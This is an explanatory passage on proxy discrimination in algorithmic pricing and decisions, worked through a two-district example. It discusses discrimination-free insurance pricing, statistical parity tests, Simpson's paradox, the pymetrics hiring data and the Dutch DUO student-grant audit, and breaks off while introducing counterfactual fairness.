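| North | 100 | 140 |
| South | 110 | 150 |

Living in South adds 10 to anyone's expected loss, and belonging to group B adds 40. An insurer that used both facts would charge each person their expected loss, which actuaries call the best-estimate price. People in group B would then pay more because of their group.

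Now suppose the insurer deletes the group from its records and sets prices by district alone. The most accurate price for each district is then its average loss. In North, 400 people at 100 and 100 people at 140 average 108. The same calculation gives 142 for South. South residents now pay 34 more than North residents, although living in South adds only 10 to anyone's loss. The other 24 comes from the difference in group membership. Group B's losses are 40 higher, and its share of residents is 60 percentage points higher in South, which adds 60% of 40, or 24, to the average loss there.

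Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, write the price without the attribute as

μ(x) = Σ μ(x,d) P(d|x)

Here x stands for the permitted features, d for the group, and μ(x,d) for the best-estimate price. P(d|x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group d, so the formula contains a guess about the customer's group even though the insurer never explicitly makes one. They treat this as a form of omitted variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome, the variables correlated with it take on part of its effect. Any method that predicts losses as accurately as possible from the district will produce 108 and 142, even if nobody intends the district to stand in for the group.

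People who are in the minority group in their district get the least accurate prices. The 100 members of group A in South each pay 142 for an expected loss of 110, because most of their neighbours belong to group B. The 100 members of group B in North each pay 108 for an expected loss of 140.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, give two conditions for this kind of proxying. The permitted features must carry information about the attribute, and expected losses must differ by attribute among people who share those features. If everyone in North had an expected loss of 100 and everyone in South 110, the insurer would charge those amounts. The address would reveal people's groups just as accurately as before, but the prices would contain no group effect. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a feature's proxy capacity how much harm the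 feature does.

The correlation can also come from an insurer's own customer base. A rival with the same expected losses, but whose customers were 60% group A in North and 60% group B in South, would charge 116 and 134, a difference of 18 instead of 34. The price of insuring the same house would therefore depend on who else the company insured.

### Comparing models with and without the attribute

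An auditor who has data on the attribute can look for this shift directly. Tschantz describes a test that fits one model with the attribute and one without it, then compares how heavily each relies on the suspected proxy. In the town, the extra charge for South falls from 34 to 10 when the model includes the group, so 24 of the original 34 stood in for the group.

According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission applied this reasoning in 2007 to find out whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in models of car insurance claims. The paper treats that investigation as a precedent for the Colorado insurance regulator's approach. New York's regulator requires insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not serve as proxies for a protected class in ways that may lead to unfair or unlawful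 discrimination.

Tschantz points out a weakness in the test, which is that its answer can depend on which variable the auditor suspects. If we set prices by group alone, members of group B pay 46 more than members of group A, and the difference falls to 40 when district is added to the model. By the same logic, group is a weak proxy for district. The test also assumes that a model will switch to the protected attribute when it becomes available, which happens only if the attribute is more closely related to the outcome than the suspected proxy is.

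### Averaging over the groups

An insurer can remove the group effect and still use the district. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a correction of this kind, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed it for insurance. The insurer first fits a model that includes the protected attribute, so that the model attributes the right effect to each variable. It then calculates each customer's price by averaging over the groups:

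h(x) = Σ μ(x,d) P(d)

This formula differs from the earlier one only in using P(d), the group's share of all customers, instead of P(d|x), so a South address no longer raises the weight on group B. Each group makes up half of the town's customers, so the price in North is the average of 100 and 140, which is 120, and the price in South is the average of 110 and 150, which is 130. The difference of 10 is the true effect of the district.

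The table compares four ways of setting prices. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's price and expected loss.

| Price depends on | North | South | Typical error | Average for group A | Average for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District and group | 100 or 140 | 110 or 150 | 0 | 102 | 148 |
| District | 108 | 142 | 16 | 114.8 | 135.2 |
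| District, corrected | 120 | 130 | 20 | 122 | 128 |
| Neither | 125 | 125 | 23 | 125 | 125 |

The correction makes prices less accurate than hiding the group does, because when the group is hidden, some of the accuracy comes from the district standing in for it. The corrected prices are still more accurate than prices set without the district. Pope and Sydnor make this comparison with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to identify unemployed people likely to exhaust their benefits. They report that their method removes proxy effects and preserves predictive accuracy better than banning the contentious variables.

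The corrected prices still fail statistical parity. Group B pays 128 on average and group A pays 122, because more of group B lives in the district where everyone's losses are higher. This is a general feature of the method. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues construct a case where the protected attribute adds no information about losses once the insurer knows the other features. They consider the natural price in that case free of discrimination, but it fails the three most popular group fairness tests.

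The corrected prices in the town also exactly cover the losses, but the method does not guarantee this. Suppose the expected loss for group B in South were 170 instead of 150. The average loss would be 133, but the corrected prices would be 120 and 140, so the insurer would lose an average of 3 per customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that the insurer can average with weights other than the groups' actual shares, for instance to make the prices cover the losses. Here, a weight of 56% on group B would achieve that. The weight would be the same for every customer, so a South address would still not count as evidence of belonging to group B.

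Other corrections divide the cost differently. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) constructs a premium that is insensitive to the protected attribute. In its example with male and female customers, the riskiest customers would pay more than the best-estimate price for men, the more expensive group, and so more than the expected loss of either a man or a woman with the same level of risk.

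An insurer needs to know which group each of its past customers belongs to in order to estimate the four losses, but it does not have to ask new customers for theirs. A company that takes unawareness to mean never collecting the attribute therefore cannot make this correction. Prince and Schwarcz list both parts of the solution among possible reforms in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). The law could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the variables nobody objects to.

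### How much of a price is proxying?

The correction also gives auditors a standard against which to measure existing prices. Lindholm and colleagues count a set of prices as free of proxying if it has the form

c + Σ v(d) μ(x,d)

where c is a constant and the v(d) are weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1 at most. The constant and the weights must be the same for every customer. The researchers find the prices of this form that are closest to the insurer's actual prices, and take the average squared difference between the two. Dividing by the variance of the actual prices gives a score from 0, for no proxying, to 1.

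In the town, the closest acceptable prices to 108 and 142 are 120 and 130. Each actual price differs from the acceptable one by 12, and from the overall average of 125 by 17. The score is 12² / 17², or about 0.50. The actual prices differ by 34, and proxying accounts for 24 of that, or 71%. The score is lower than that share because it uses squares.

They measure violations of statistical parity separately, as the share of the variance in prices that lies between the groups' average prices. In the town, this share is 0.36 for both the prices of 108 and 142 and the corrected prices of 120 and 130. The correction cuts the gap between the groups' average prices from 20.4 to 6, but the share stays the same because all the price differences shrink in the same proportion. An auditor who reported only the share would miss this improvement, and should also report the gap in money.

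An auditor can calculate the proxying score for any list of prices without knowing how the insurer set them. But the calculation requires the best-estimate prices for each group, so someone must have data that links the protected attribute to losses. Lindholm and colleagues applied their measures to real motor insurance data, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and found substantial proxying for one ethnic group. Younger drivers in one group were more heavily affected, which an average over all customers would have hidden.

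Abootalebi and colleagues split a single feature's effect on price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. Their method calculates the price using two separate values of the feature, one to determine the losses and one to determine the probable group. For a customer who moves from North to South, using South's losses but keeping North's mix of groups gives a price of 118 (80% of 110 plus 20% of 150). The increase from 108 to 118 is the direct effect of the district. Switching to South's mix of groups raises the price to 142, and this increase of 24 is the proxy effect. The insurer does not have to refit its model.

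They applied this to a set of motor insurance policies with gender as the protected attribute. Age was by far the strongest predictor of gender in these data, but still a weak one. They estimated that the odds of a 60-year-old customer being a woman were about two thirds of the odds for a 20-year-old. The proxy effects of gender were systematic but small, both here and in a second insurance dataset. Together with the findings on ethnicity, this suggests that the size of the problem varies a great deal between attributes and portfolios, so an insurer has to measure it.

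### What deleting a feature costs

Some laws ban the proxy, which removes the need to measure its effect. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the example of the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which defines genetic information broadly enough to cover family medical history, the use of genetic counselling and participation in genetic research. An insurer therefore cannot replace a forbidden genetic test with a question about the health of the applicant's parents. Regulators in Washington State have moved to restrict or ban credit-based insurance scores because the scores may be proxies for race and socioeconomic status, even if they predict claims.

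In the town, deleting the district would end the proxying, because the insurer would have no other feature to use and would charge everyone 125. Its typical error would rise from 16 to 23. A real model has many other features, so removing one usually raises its error less.

Sharma measured how removing a proxy affects a model's performance, using 2018 Californian census data in which a low level of education helped predict membership of the category "some other race". A model predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year had an AUC of 0.896 with education among its inputs and 0.887 without it. The loss was small for such an important feature, probably because occupation and other features carry much of the same information.

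Sharma proposes altering a proxy feature instead of removing it, most simply by trimming its values. Anyone with 40 years of credit history is well past youth, so the length of the history reveals something about age, which American lenders may not freely use. If the lender records everything above 15 years as 15, the feature no longer separates the middle-aged from the old, but it still separates new borrowers from established ones.

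The full method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from their other features, then adds it to the original value. The adjuster is trained to reduce the highest share that the group reaches in any region of the feature, which is the quantity in Sharma's detection test. A penalty on large corrections preserves some of the original information. The adjuster needs the protected attribute only during training.

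The table gives the results for an adjuster that uses a neural network. The last column shows how much of education's contribution to the AUC remained after the change.

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any region | Contribution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 100% |
| Adjusted, high penalty | 0.240 | 89% |
| Adjusted, medium penalty | 0.161 | 77% |
| Adjusted, low penalty | 0.140 | 51% |
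| Original plus random noise | 0.256 | 11% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0% |

The medium penalty gives the best trade-off here, since it removes most of the excess concentration and keeps about three quarters of the contribution. Random noise is much worse, because it blurs the useful information along with the revealing part. At a penalty higher than any in the table, the adjuster kept 98% of the contribution but hardly changed the feature, and the group's highest share was still 0.291. A decision-tree adjuster gave similar results. The experiment covers one feature and one group, and an address could behave differently.

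The method also has a logical limit, because the adjuster calculates its correction from features that the main model receives too. A flexible enough model could learn to reproduce the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The adjusted feature reveals less on its own, but the features together reveal as much as before.

### When strong proxies do the most damage

The insurance example assumed that the recorded losses were accurate. Ceccon and colleagues show that proxies can do more harm when the records are biased against a group. They used seven public datasets, two of them collections of medical images. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes, such as a high income, to negative ones. They left the test data unchanged.

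They then measured the difference between the two groups in how often the model correctly identified positive cases. The table also shows the AUC of another model that predicted the protected attribute from the other features.

| Dataset and attribute | AUC for guessing the attribute | Gap with original records | Gap with all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
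| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS reoffending, ethnicity | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet with the original records the model recognised disease about equally often in men and women. Once the records were biased, the gap between men and women became one of the largest in the table. A model can reproduce a bias against one group only if it can tell the groups apart. Where the proxies were weak, as in the Folktables data, the false records also made the model miss positive cases in the advantaged group, so the gap grew less.

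Changing every positive outcome is an extreme test, but changing a fifth of them already raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in the Adult data and from 0.01 to 0.09 for the X-rays. The datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so the table alone is modest evidence of the proxies' effect. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one at a time within the same dataset, biased records had less effect on the gap.

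With the records left unchanged, removing the feature most closely correlated with marital status made the model for the Adult data much fairer. Doing the same made almost no difference in the Folktables data, where the proxies were weak and the gap was already small. These results support deletion as a remedy when a dataset has strong proxies and there is reason to distrust its records. If the records are accurate, the deleted feature may have done little harm.

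### Enforcing parity without the attribute

Another approach leaves the proxies in the model and trains it to produce equal results across groups. Training uses each person's group to penalise unequal rates, but the finished model makes its decisions without that information, so the approach seems to avoid both unequal results and unequal treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that it achieves equal rates by rewarding traits typical of the disadvantaged group.

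One example uses invented hiring data that records each candidate's work experience and hair length. Only experience matters for the job. The men have more of it on average, and the women tend to have longer hair. An ordinary model hires on experience and is right 96% of the time, but it hires women at only 26% of the rate for men. A model trained for parity brings the rates almost level by giving credit for long hair, and its accuracy falls to 74%. It rejects some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired and hires some long-haired men in their place.

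The same thing happened with data on graduate admissions in computer science. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains that the model trained for parity favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A measure meant to help women therefore put women applying to study machine learning at a disadvantage. The paper warns that, over time, such a model could discourage women from entering the fields where they are scarce.

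Lipton and colleagues find that using the attribute openly, with a different cutoff for each group, works better. The employer ranks the women by experience, ranks the men by experience, and hires from the top of both lists until the hiring rates are as close as it wants. No woman loses her place to a less experienced woman, and hair length does not affect the decision. This method also loses the least accuracy for a given degree of parity. But it treats people differently because of a protected attribute, which anti-discrimination law often forbids.

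Later theory supports the central point. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity when the attribute is unavailable at the time of prediction. They build on an earlier proof that these predictions depend on an implicit guess about each person's group:

Δ(x) = P(B|x) / P(B) − P(A|x) / P(A)

This is zero for people whose features carry no information about their group. In the town it is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 for South and −1.2 for North. The most accurate model that satisfies parity still uses the proxies, but to offset the difference between the groups.

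The simplest way for an insurer to attempt parity is to guess each customer's group and correct the price as if the guess were true. Generali Lince and colleagues find that this generally fails. With prices of 108 in North and 142 in South, group B pays 20.4 more than group A on average. The insurer could close that gap by adding 10.2 to the price for everyone in group A and subtracting 10.2 for everyone in group B. If it guesses groups from districts, it adds 10.2 for everyone in North and subtracts 10.2 for everyone in South. One customer in five then gets the wrong correction, and group B still pays about 8 more on average.

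## How do proxies complicate a test of statistical parity?

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. The test is popular with auditors because they need to know only each person's group and the decision that person received. They do not need access to the model or a record of who later repaid a loan or broke a rule. However, when a decision depends on a proxy such as the district, auditors can disagree about whether the resulting gap between groups counts against the decision-maker.

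Suppose a lender in the two-district town approves 70% of applicants in North and 40% in South, whatever their group.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| North | 280 of 400 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| South | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Total | 320 of 500 (64%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |

The rates differ by 18 percentage points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 46/64, or 0.72. The American four-fifths rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as suspect, so the lender fails.

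We can split the gap into two factors:

(70% − 40%) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18 points

The first factor is how much the lender's decisions depend on the district (proxy use), and the second is how far the district separates the groups (proxy capacity). If either were zero, there would be no gap.

### Differences, ratios and chance

The difference and the ratio can lead to opposite verdicts. A lender that approved 94% of one group and 76% of the other would have the same 18-point gap, but its ratio of 0.81 would pass. An employer that hired 6% of one group and 4% of the other would have a gap of only two points, but its ratio of 0.67 would fail. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The town's lender refuses 54% of group B and 36% of group A, so group B is one and a half times as likely to be refused.

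A low ratio can also arise by chance, so American employment guidance asks for statistical significance as well. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual calculation:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. For the town, z is 5.7. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 1.8, so the gap would not count as significant and the lender would pass the test.

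### Comparing people from the same district

The lender can reply that it treats the two groups identically in each district. It can make this defence under a version of the test called conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates across groups among people who share the same values of features accepted as legitimate. In the town, the gap is zero within both North and South, so the lender passes if district is a legitimate feature and fails if it is not. More data on approvals would not settle whether district is legitimate.

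The idea goes back to work by the computer scientists Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who in 2013 proposed splitting a gap into an "explainable" part and a remainder that they treated as discrimination. The explainable part is the gap that would exist if the groups differed only in how they were spread over the accepted feature:

explained gap = Σ r(e) × ( P(e|A) − P(e|B) )

For each value e of the feature, r(e) is the approval rate that would apply to everyone with that value. For our lender, the part of the gap that district explains is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which is the whole gap.

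The choice of r(e) matters when the lender also treats the groups differently. Suppose it approves 75% of group A and 60% of group B in North, and 50% and 30% in South. The total gap is now 34 points. If we use each district's actual approval rate for r(e), South's rate is low partly because most people there belong to group B, which the lender treats less favourably. District then appears to explain 22.8 points of the gap. Kamiran and colleagues instead use the simple average of the two groups' rates in each district, which reduces the explained part to 16.5 points and leaves 17.5 as discrimination.

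Conditional parity becomes meaningless if the auditor controls for too many features. A model without randomness gives the same result to everyone with the same inputs, so if it omits the protected attribute and the auditor controls for all its inputs, it will pass however much harm it does. DUO's scoring rule would have passed if the auditor had compared only students with the same education type, age band and distance band.

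### When leaving out a factor misleads

The standard example of a gap that disappears comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. The women's rate was 0.78 of the men's, just below four fifths. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues looked at the 101 departments separately and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

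An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would have blamed the admissions committees for a pattern that arose before they saw an application. The mistake would come from omitted-variable bias, which also made the insurer's price for South too high in the previous section. When a gap reverses or disappears after such a split, the effect is called Simpson's paradox.

Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that splitting by department could itself mislead if something unrecorded affected both where people applied and whether they were admitted. The same can happen in the town. Suppose savings help people both to live in North and to get a loan, and members of group B need savings more than others do to find a home there. The approvals in North could then look like this.

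| Applicants in North | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| With savings | 180 of 200 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Without savings | 100 of 200 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 280 of 400 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The lender favours group A among savers and among non-savers, but the overall rates are equal because more of group B's applicants have savings. An auditor without data on savings would see no gap in North.

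Bhadane and colleagues propose a test that allows for a hidden factor of this kind. It uses an inequality that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. Applied to Berkeley, it requires that for every department d,

Σₐ maxₛ P(d, a | s) ≤ 1

Here s is the applicant's sex, d is the department, and a is the decision. For each decision, we compute the share of each sex that applied to d and received that decision, and take the larger share. We then add the two results. If the total exceeds 1 for any department, a hidden factor linking department and admission cannot explain the data alone, and sex must have affected the decision more directly.

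A violation would be strong evidence, but we learn little from a pass, especially where the proxy is strong. In the town, the total is 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80 for North and 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80 for South. Neither total could ever exceed 1, because the shares of the two groups living in North (80% of group A and 20% of group B) add up to 100%, as do the shares living in South. Even a lender that approved everyone in group A and no one in group B would satisfy the inequality.

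### When the control carries the discrimination

The opposite mistake is to control for a feature that has no proper bearing on the decision. Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel (2018) call this included-variable bias in *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact*. If a lender marks down applicants from South for no good reason, comparing people only within South hides the penalty the auditor should be looking for.

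One remedy is to control for risk instead of individual features. The auditor uses all available information to estimate how likely each person is to repay, then compares the groups among people with the same estimate. District still counts, but only as far as it helps predict repayment.

Two versions of the town show the difference. In the first, 70% of applicants in North and 40% in South would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people, so there is no gap in approval rates between equally reliable members of the two groups. In the second, 60% of each group would repay in both districts. The lender approves all the reliable applicants in North, along with 50 unreliable ones, but only two thirds of the reliable applicants in South. It now approves 280 of the 300 reliable applicants in group A (93%) and 220 of the 300 in group B (73%).

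The two versions have identical approval rates by group and district. Both fail statistical parity and pass parity conditional on district, so only the comparison by risk distinguishes them.

That comparison needs trustworthy data on outcomes, which auditors often lack. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment data on the people it refused. The records may also be biased against one group, in which case the risk estimates will repeat the bias. Jung and colleagues recommend checking how far unmeasured factors could change the result.

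### Should an auditor control for the address?

The best argument for controlling for neighbourhood is that the lender did not create the residential pattern and may have sound reasons to care about location. If houses in South flood more often, a lender that accurately accounted for flood risk would fail the unconditional test. It could pass only by refusing safe loans in North or making risky ones in South. An unconditional test may also lead people to seek a remedy from the wrong institution. At Berkeley, changing how committees judged applications would not have changed which departments women applied to.

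The best argument against controlling for district is that people do not choose their addresses freely. Saxena and colleagues argue that a ZIP code can be almost impossible for poorer American families to change, because landlords turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers even when the voucher would cover a home in a better area. If housing discrimination keeps group B in South, an auditor who controls for district excuses the lender for passing that discrimination on, even though a refused applicant suffers the same harm whether the lender used her race or her postcode.

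The unconditional gap measures how unequally the decisions fall on the two groups, and the conditional gap measures how much of that inequality remains after accepting a particular justification. It therefore makes sense to report both, and to ask the lender for evidence that the district predicts repayment before relying on the conditional gap. Whether that evidence amounts to a legal justification is a separate matter.

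### How the map changes the result

An auditor who controls for location still has to choose the areas. Suppose the auditor divides the town into East and West instead of using the border between North and South, and each new area contains half of each group's applicants from North and half of each group's applicants from South. The lender's decisions are the same under either division.

| | Division into North and South | Division into East and West |
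|---|---|---|
| Approval rates of the two areas | 70% and 40% | 55% and 55% |
| Gap between groups within each area | 0 points | 18 points |

An auditor checking whether the lender treats all areas alike would find a large difference on the first map and none on the second. But the lender would satisfy conditional parity between the groups on the first map and violate it on the second.

Geographers have known about this since 1934 and have called it the modifiable areal unit problem since 1979. Saxena and colleagues distinguish between a zonal effect, which depends on where the boundaries are, and a scale effect, which depends on how large the areas are. They add that few divisions of space are accepted by everyone, whereas for income, for example, an auditor can use tax thresholds.

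Because of the scale effect, the same decisions can pass a parity test by county and fail it by street. Suppose the county of North has two streets, each with 200 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. The lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B on the first street, and 60% of group A and 80% of group B on the second. Across the county it approves 70% of each group, although on each street the approval rates differ by 20 points and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75.

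Smaller areas are not always better, because they contain fewer people. On the first street z is about 3.0, and on the second about 2.6. If the streets were a tenth as long, z would be below 1 on both, and the auditor could not tell the gaps from chance. Smaller areas also tend to be less mixed, so the comparison depends on the few people who live among members of the other group. If the auditor controlled for exact address, most households would have nobody to compare with, and the test would find no gaps.

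An auditor can sensibly start with the geographic unit the decision-maker uses. If a lender sets its rules by ZIP code, testing by county can hide what the lender does. DUO measured distance between six-character postcodes, so a student who lived a few doors from her parents in the same postcode had a distance of zero. The auditor should also choose the map before seeing the results and repeat the test at another scale, because an auditor who tries many maps can probably find one that gives the desired answer.

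### Hiring tools that pass on average

At Berkeley, a gap in the overall figures disappeared when Bickel and colleagues looked at each department. Bommasani and colleagues found the reverse in hiring. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

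Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to separate the results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score 0.5 or more, and employers typically reject the rest.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

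Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out any with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 136 of 772 positions met this standard. Running so many tests would produce some false alarms, and after a correction for this, 82 positions (10.6%) remained.

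These positions were popular and received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had an adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of applications.

Pooling can hide such gaps when they offset one another. Bommasani and colleagues imagine a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet recommends men and women at equal rates overall. Pooling can also hide a gap if a group applies more often to positions where the tool recommends nearly everyone. Even when the positions were grouped by occupation, the problem was visible only for Black and Asian applicants for jobs in architecture and engineering.

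It makes more sense to test each position separately here than to test each district separately for the lender. Each position has its own vacancy and employer, and American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. Testing by position therefore matches how the decisions were made, and the auditor does not have to accept any of the applicants' characteristics as a justification. Guidance on New York City's automated hiring law does not address the difference between pooled and separate ratios, so a vendor with figures like these could pass there.

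The findings also show the limits of looking for suspicious inputs. The games do not ask for a name or an address, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. The main weakness of the data is that about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the number of people affected, since many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The missing answers could also distort the ratios if applicants who stated their race differed from those who did not.

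### The audit of DUO

The Dutch student-grant case shows these choices in a real audit. According to Algorithm Audit's first report, suspicion arose in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had helped in disputes with DUO had a migration background. That figure was alarming, but it could not show how DUO selected students for checks, because students who find a lawyer may differ from those who do not. An audit needed the origins of everyone who received the grant, including those whom DUO never checked.

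DUO did not record students' origins, so Algorithm Audit used group totals from the national statistics office to follow the grant-holders of February 2014 through the whole process. After the rule scored the students, staff worked down each region's list and chose by hand whom to check, following written instructions. The next step was usually a home visit.

The rule labelled about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, against about 14% of those of Dutch origin. The difference grew during manual selection. Students with a non-European background made up 22.0% of all grant-holders but 63.2% of those selected. Based on the audit's total of 2,810 selected students, about 3.2% of students with a non-European background were selected, compared with 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

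| Risk category | Students | Non-European share of all students | Selected for a check | Non-European share of those selected | Likelihood of selection relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42,800 | 36% | 2,400 | 74% | 5.5 times |
| Lower | 171,810 | 15% | 640 | 25% | 1.8 times |
| Unknown | 34,050 | 38% | 140 | 60% | 2.3 times |
| All | 248,650 | 22% | 2,810 | 63% | 6.2 times |

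The three categories add up to 3,180 selected students, not 2,810. With the larger number, the selection rates would be about 3.7% and 0.6%, which hardly changes the ratio between them.

An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the favourable outcome would have missed this disparity. About 96.8% of students with a non-European background and 99.5% of students of Dutch origin avoided a check, a ratio of 0.97. When a harm is rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids it, so an auditor has to compare the rates of harm directly.

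The table also shows that among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were still 5.5 times as likely to be selected, so the score does not explain the disparity even if we accept it as legitimate. "High risk" covers two of DUO's categories, and staff started with the highest scores, which might account for some of the difference. But students with a non-European background made up only 43.5% of the top category, so choosing at random from that category alone would have left their share well short of 74%.

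Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not study what caused the disparity in this step. Staff had instructions not to visit student houses or care institutions. They also considered how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area, whether the student was registered with relatives and, again, the distance to the parents. Each of these could act as a proxy for migration background, though the group totals do not show how much each contributed.

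People with missing data can change the result of a parity test, as they did in 2019. The rule labelled students with a non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, which is close to parity, but many students with a non-European background had no known parental address and so went into the "unknown" category. If we leave that category out, the audit's counts imply that the rule labelled 48% of students with a non-European background as high risk, against 34% of everyone else. In the manual selection that followed, students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as students of Dutch origin.

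### Could real misuse explain the disparity?

DUO's best defence would be that students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. An auditor who accepted education type as a control, for example, would attribute part of the disparity to the larger number of these students in vocational education. But the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that DUO's internal investigation had found too weak a statistical link between education type and misuse. Controlling for education type would therefore introduce included-variable bias.

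Comparing students by their true risk would be better, but the data do not allow it. The 2014 visits led DUO to find misuse by 1,240 students, 86.3% of whom had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to the extra checks, since an agency finds more misuse where it looks more often. The extra checks explain the large number of findings, but not, by themselves, why visits to this group led to a finding more often. About 60% of visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding, compared with 17% of visits to everyone else, according to the audit's figures.

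That difference could reflect more misuse, the kinds of address that staff chose to visit, or the way inspectors judged what they found. Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits themselves, and the random sample was too small to settle the question. The harm to innocent students is easier to establish, because students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

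Holstege and colleagues chose statistical parity for their audit of the scoring rule, partly because they had scores for almost 300,000 students but outcomes for only 3,179. They also argue that a rule's adverse effect on different groups is crucial to investigating indirect discrimination under European law. Whether that effect is justified is a separate, later question under the law.

The government has since gone beyond its apology and accepted that the state is liable for the harm, in a letter from the education minister published in the Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2026). DUO had selected nearly 25,000 students for visits between 2012 and 2023. The government will offer €500 to those who were visited but not penalised. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to those who had to repay money or pay a fine, in addition to reversing the penalty. The offer includes students who were in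 fact living with their parents, because the government treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained.

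## What does a counterfactual fairness test do with a person's address?

Counterfactual fairness requires that a loan applicant would have received the same decision had her protected attribute been different, with everything that attribute causes changed accordingly. Statistical parity does not show this about an individual, because it compares groups. The applicant's protected attribute may have affected where she lives, so the auditor has to decide whether to change her address too, and the result of the test often depends on that decision.

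### Causal graphs and the red car

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The graph "race → district → credit score" means that race affects where people live and that the district affects the score. Each variable has an equation that calculates it from its causes and from background factors, which nothing else in the graph affects. An auditor who has the equations can set one variable to a new value, keep the other equations unchanged and calculate the resulting values of the other variables.

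Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use such a model to define a fair predictor. For a person with attribute a and other features x, they require that

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | x, a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would get if we set her attribute to a′ and recalculated everything that depends on it. Both sides use her actual x and a, because these are our evidence about her background factors.

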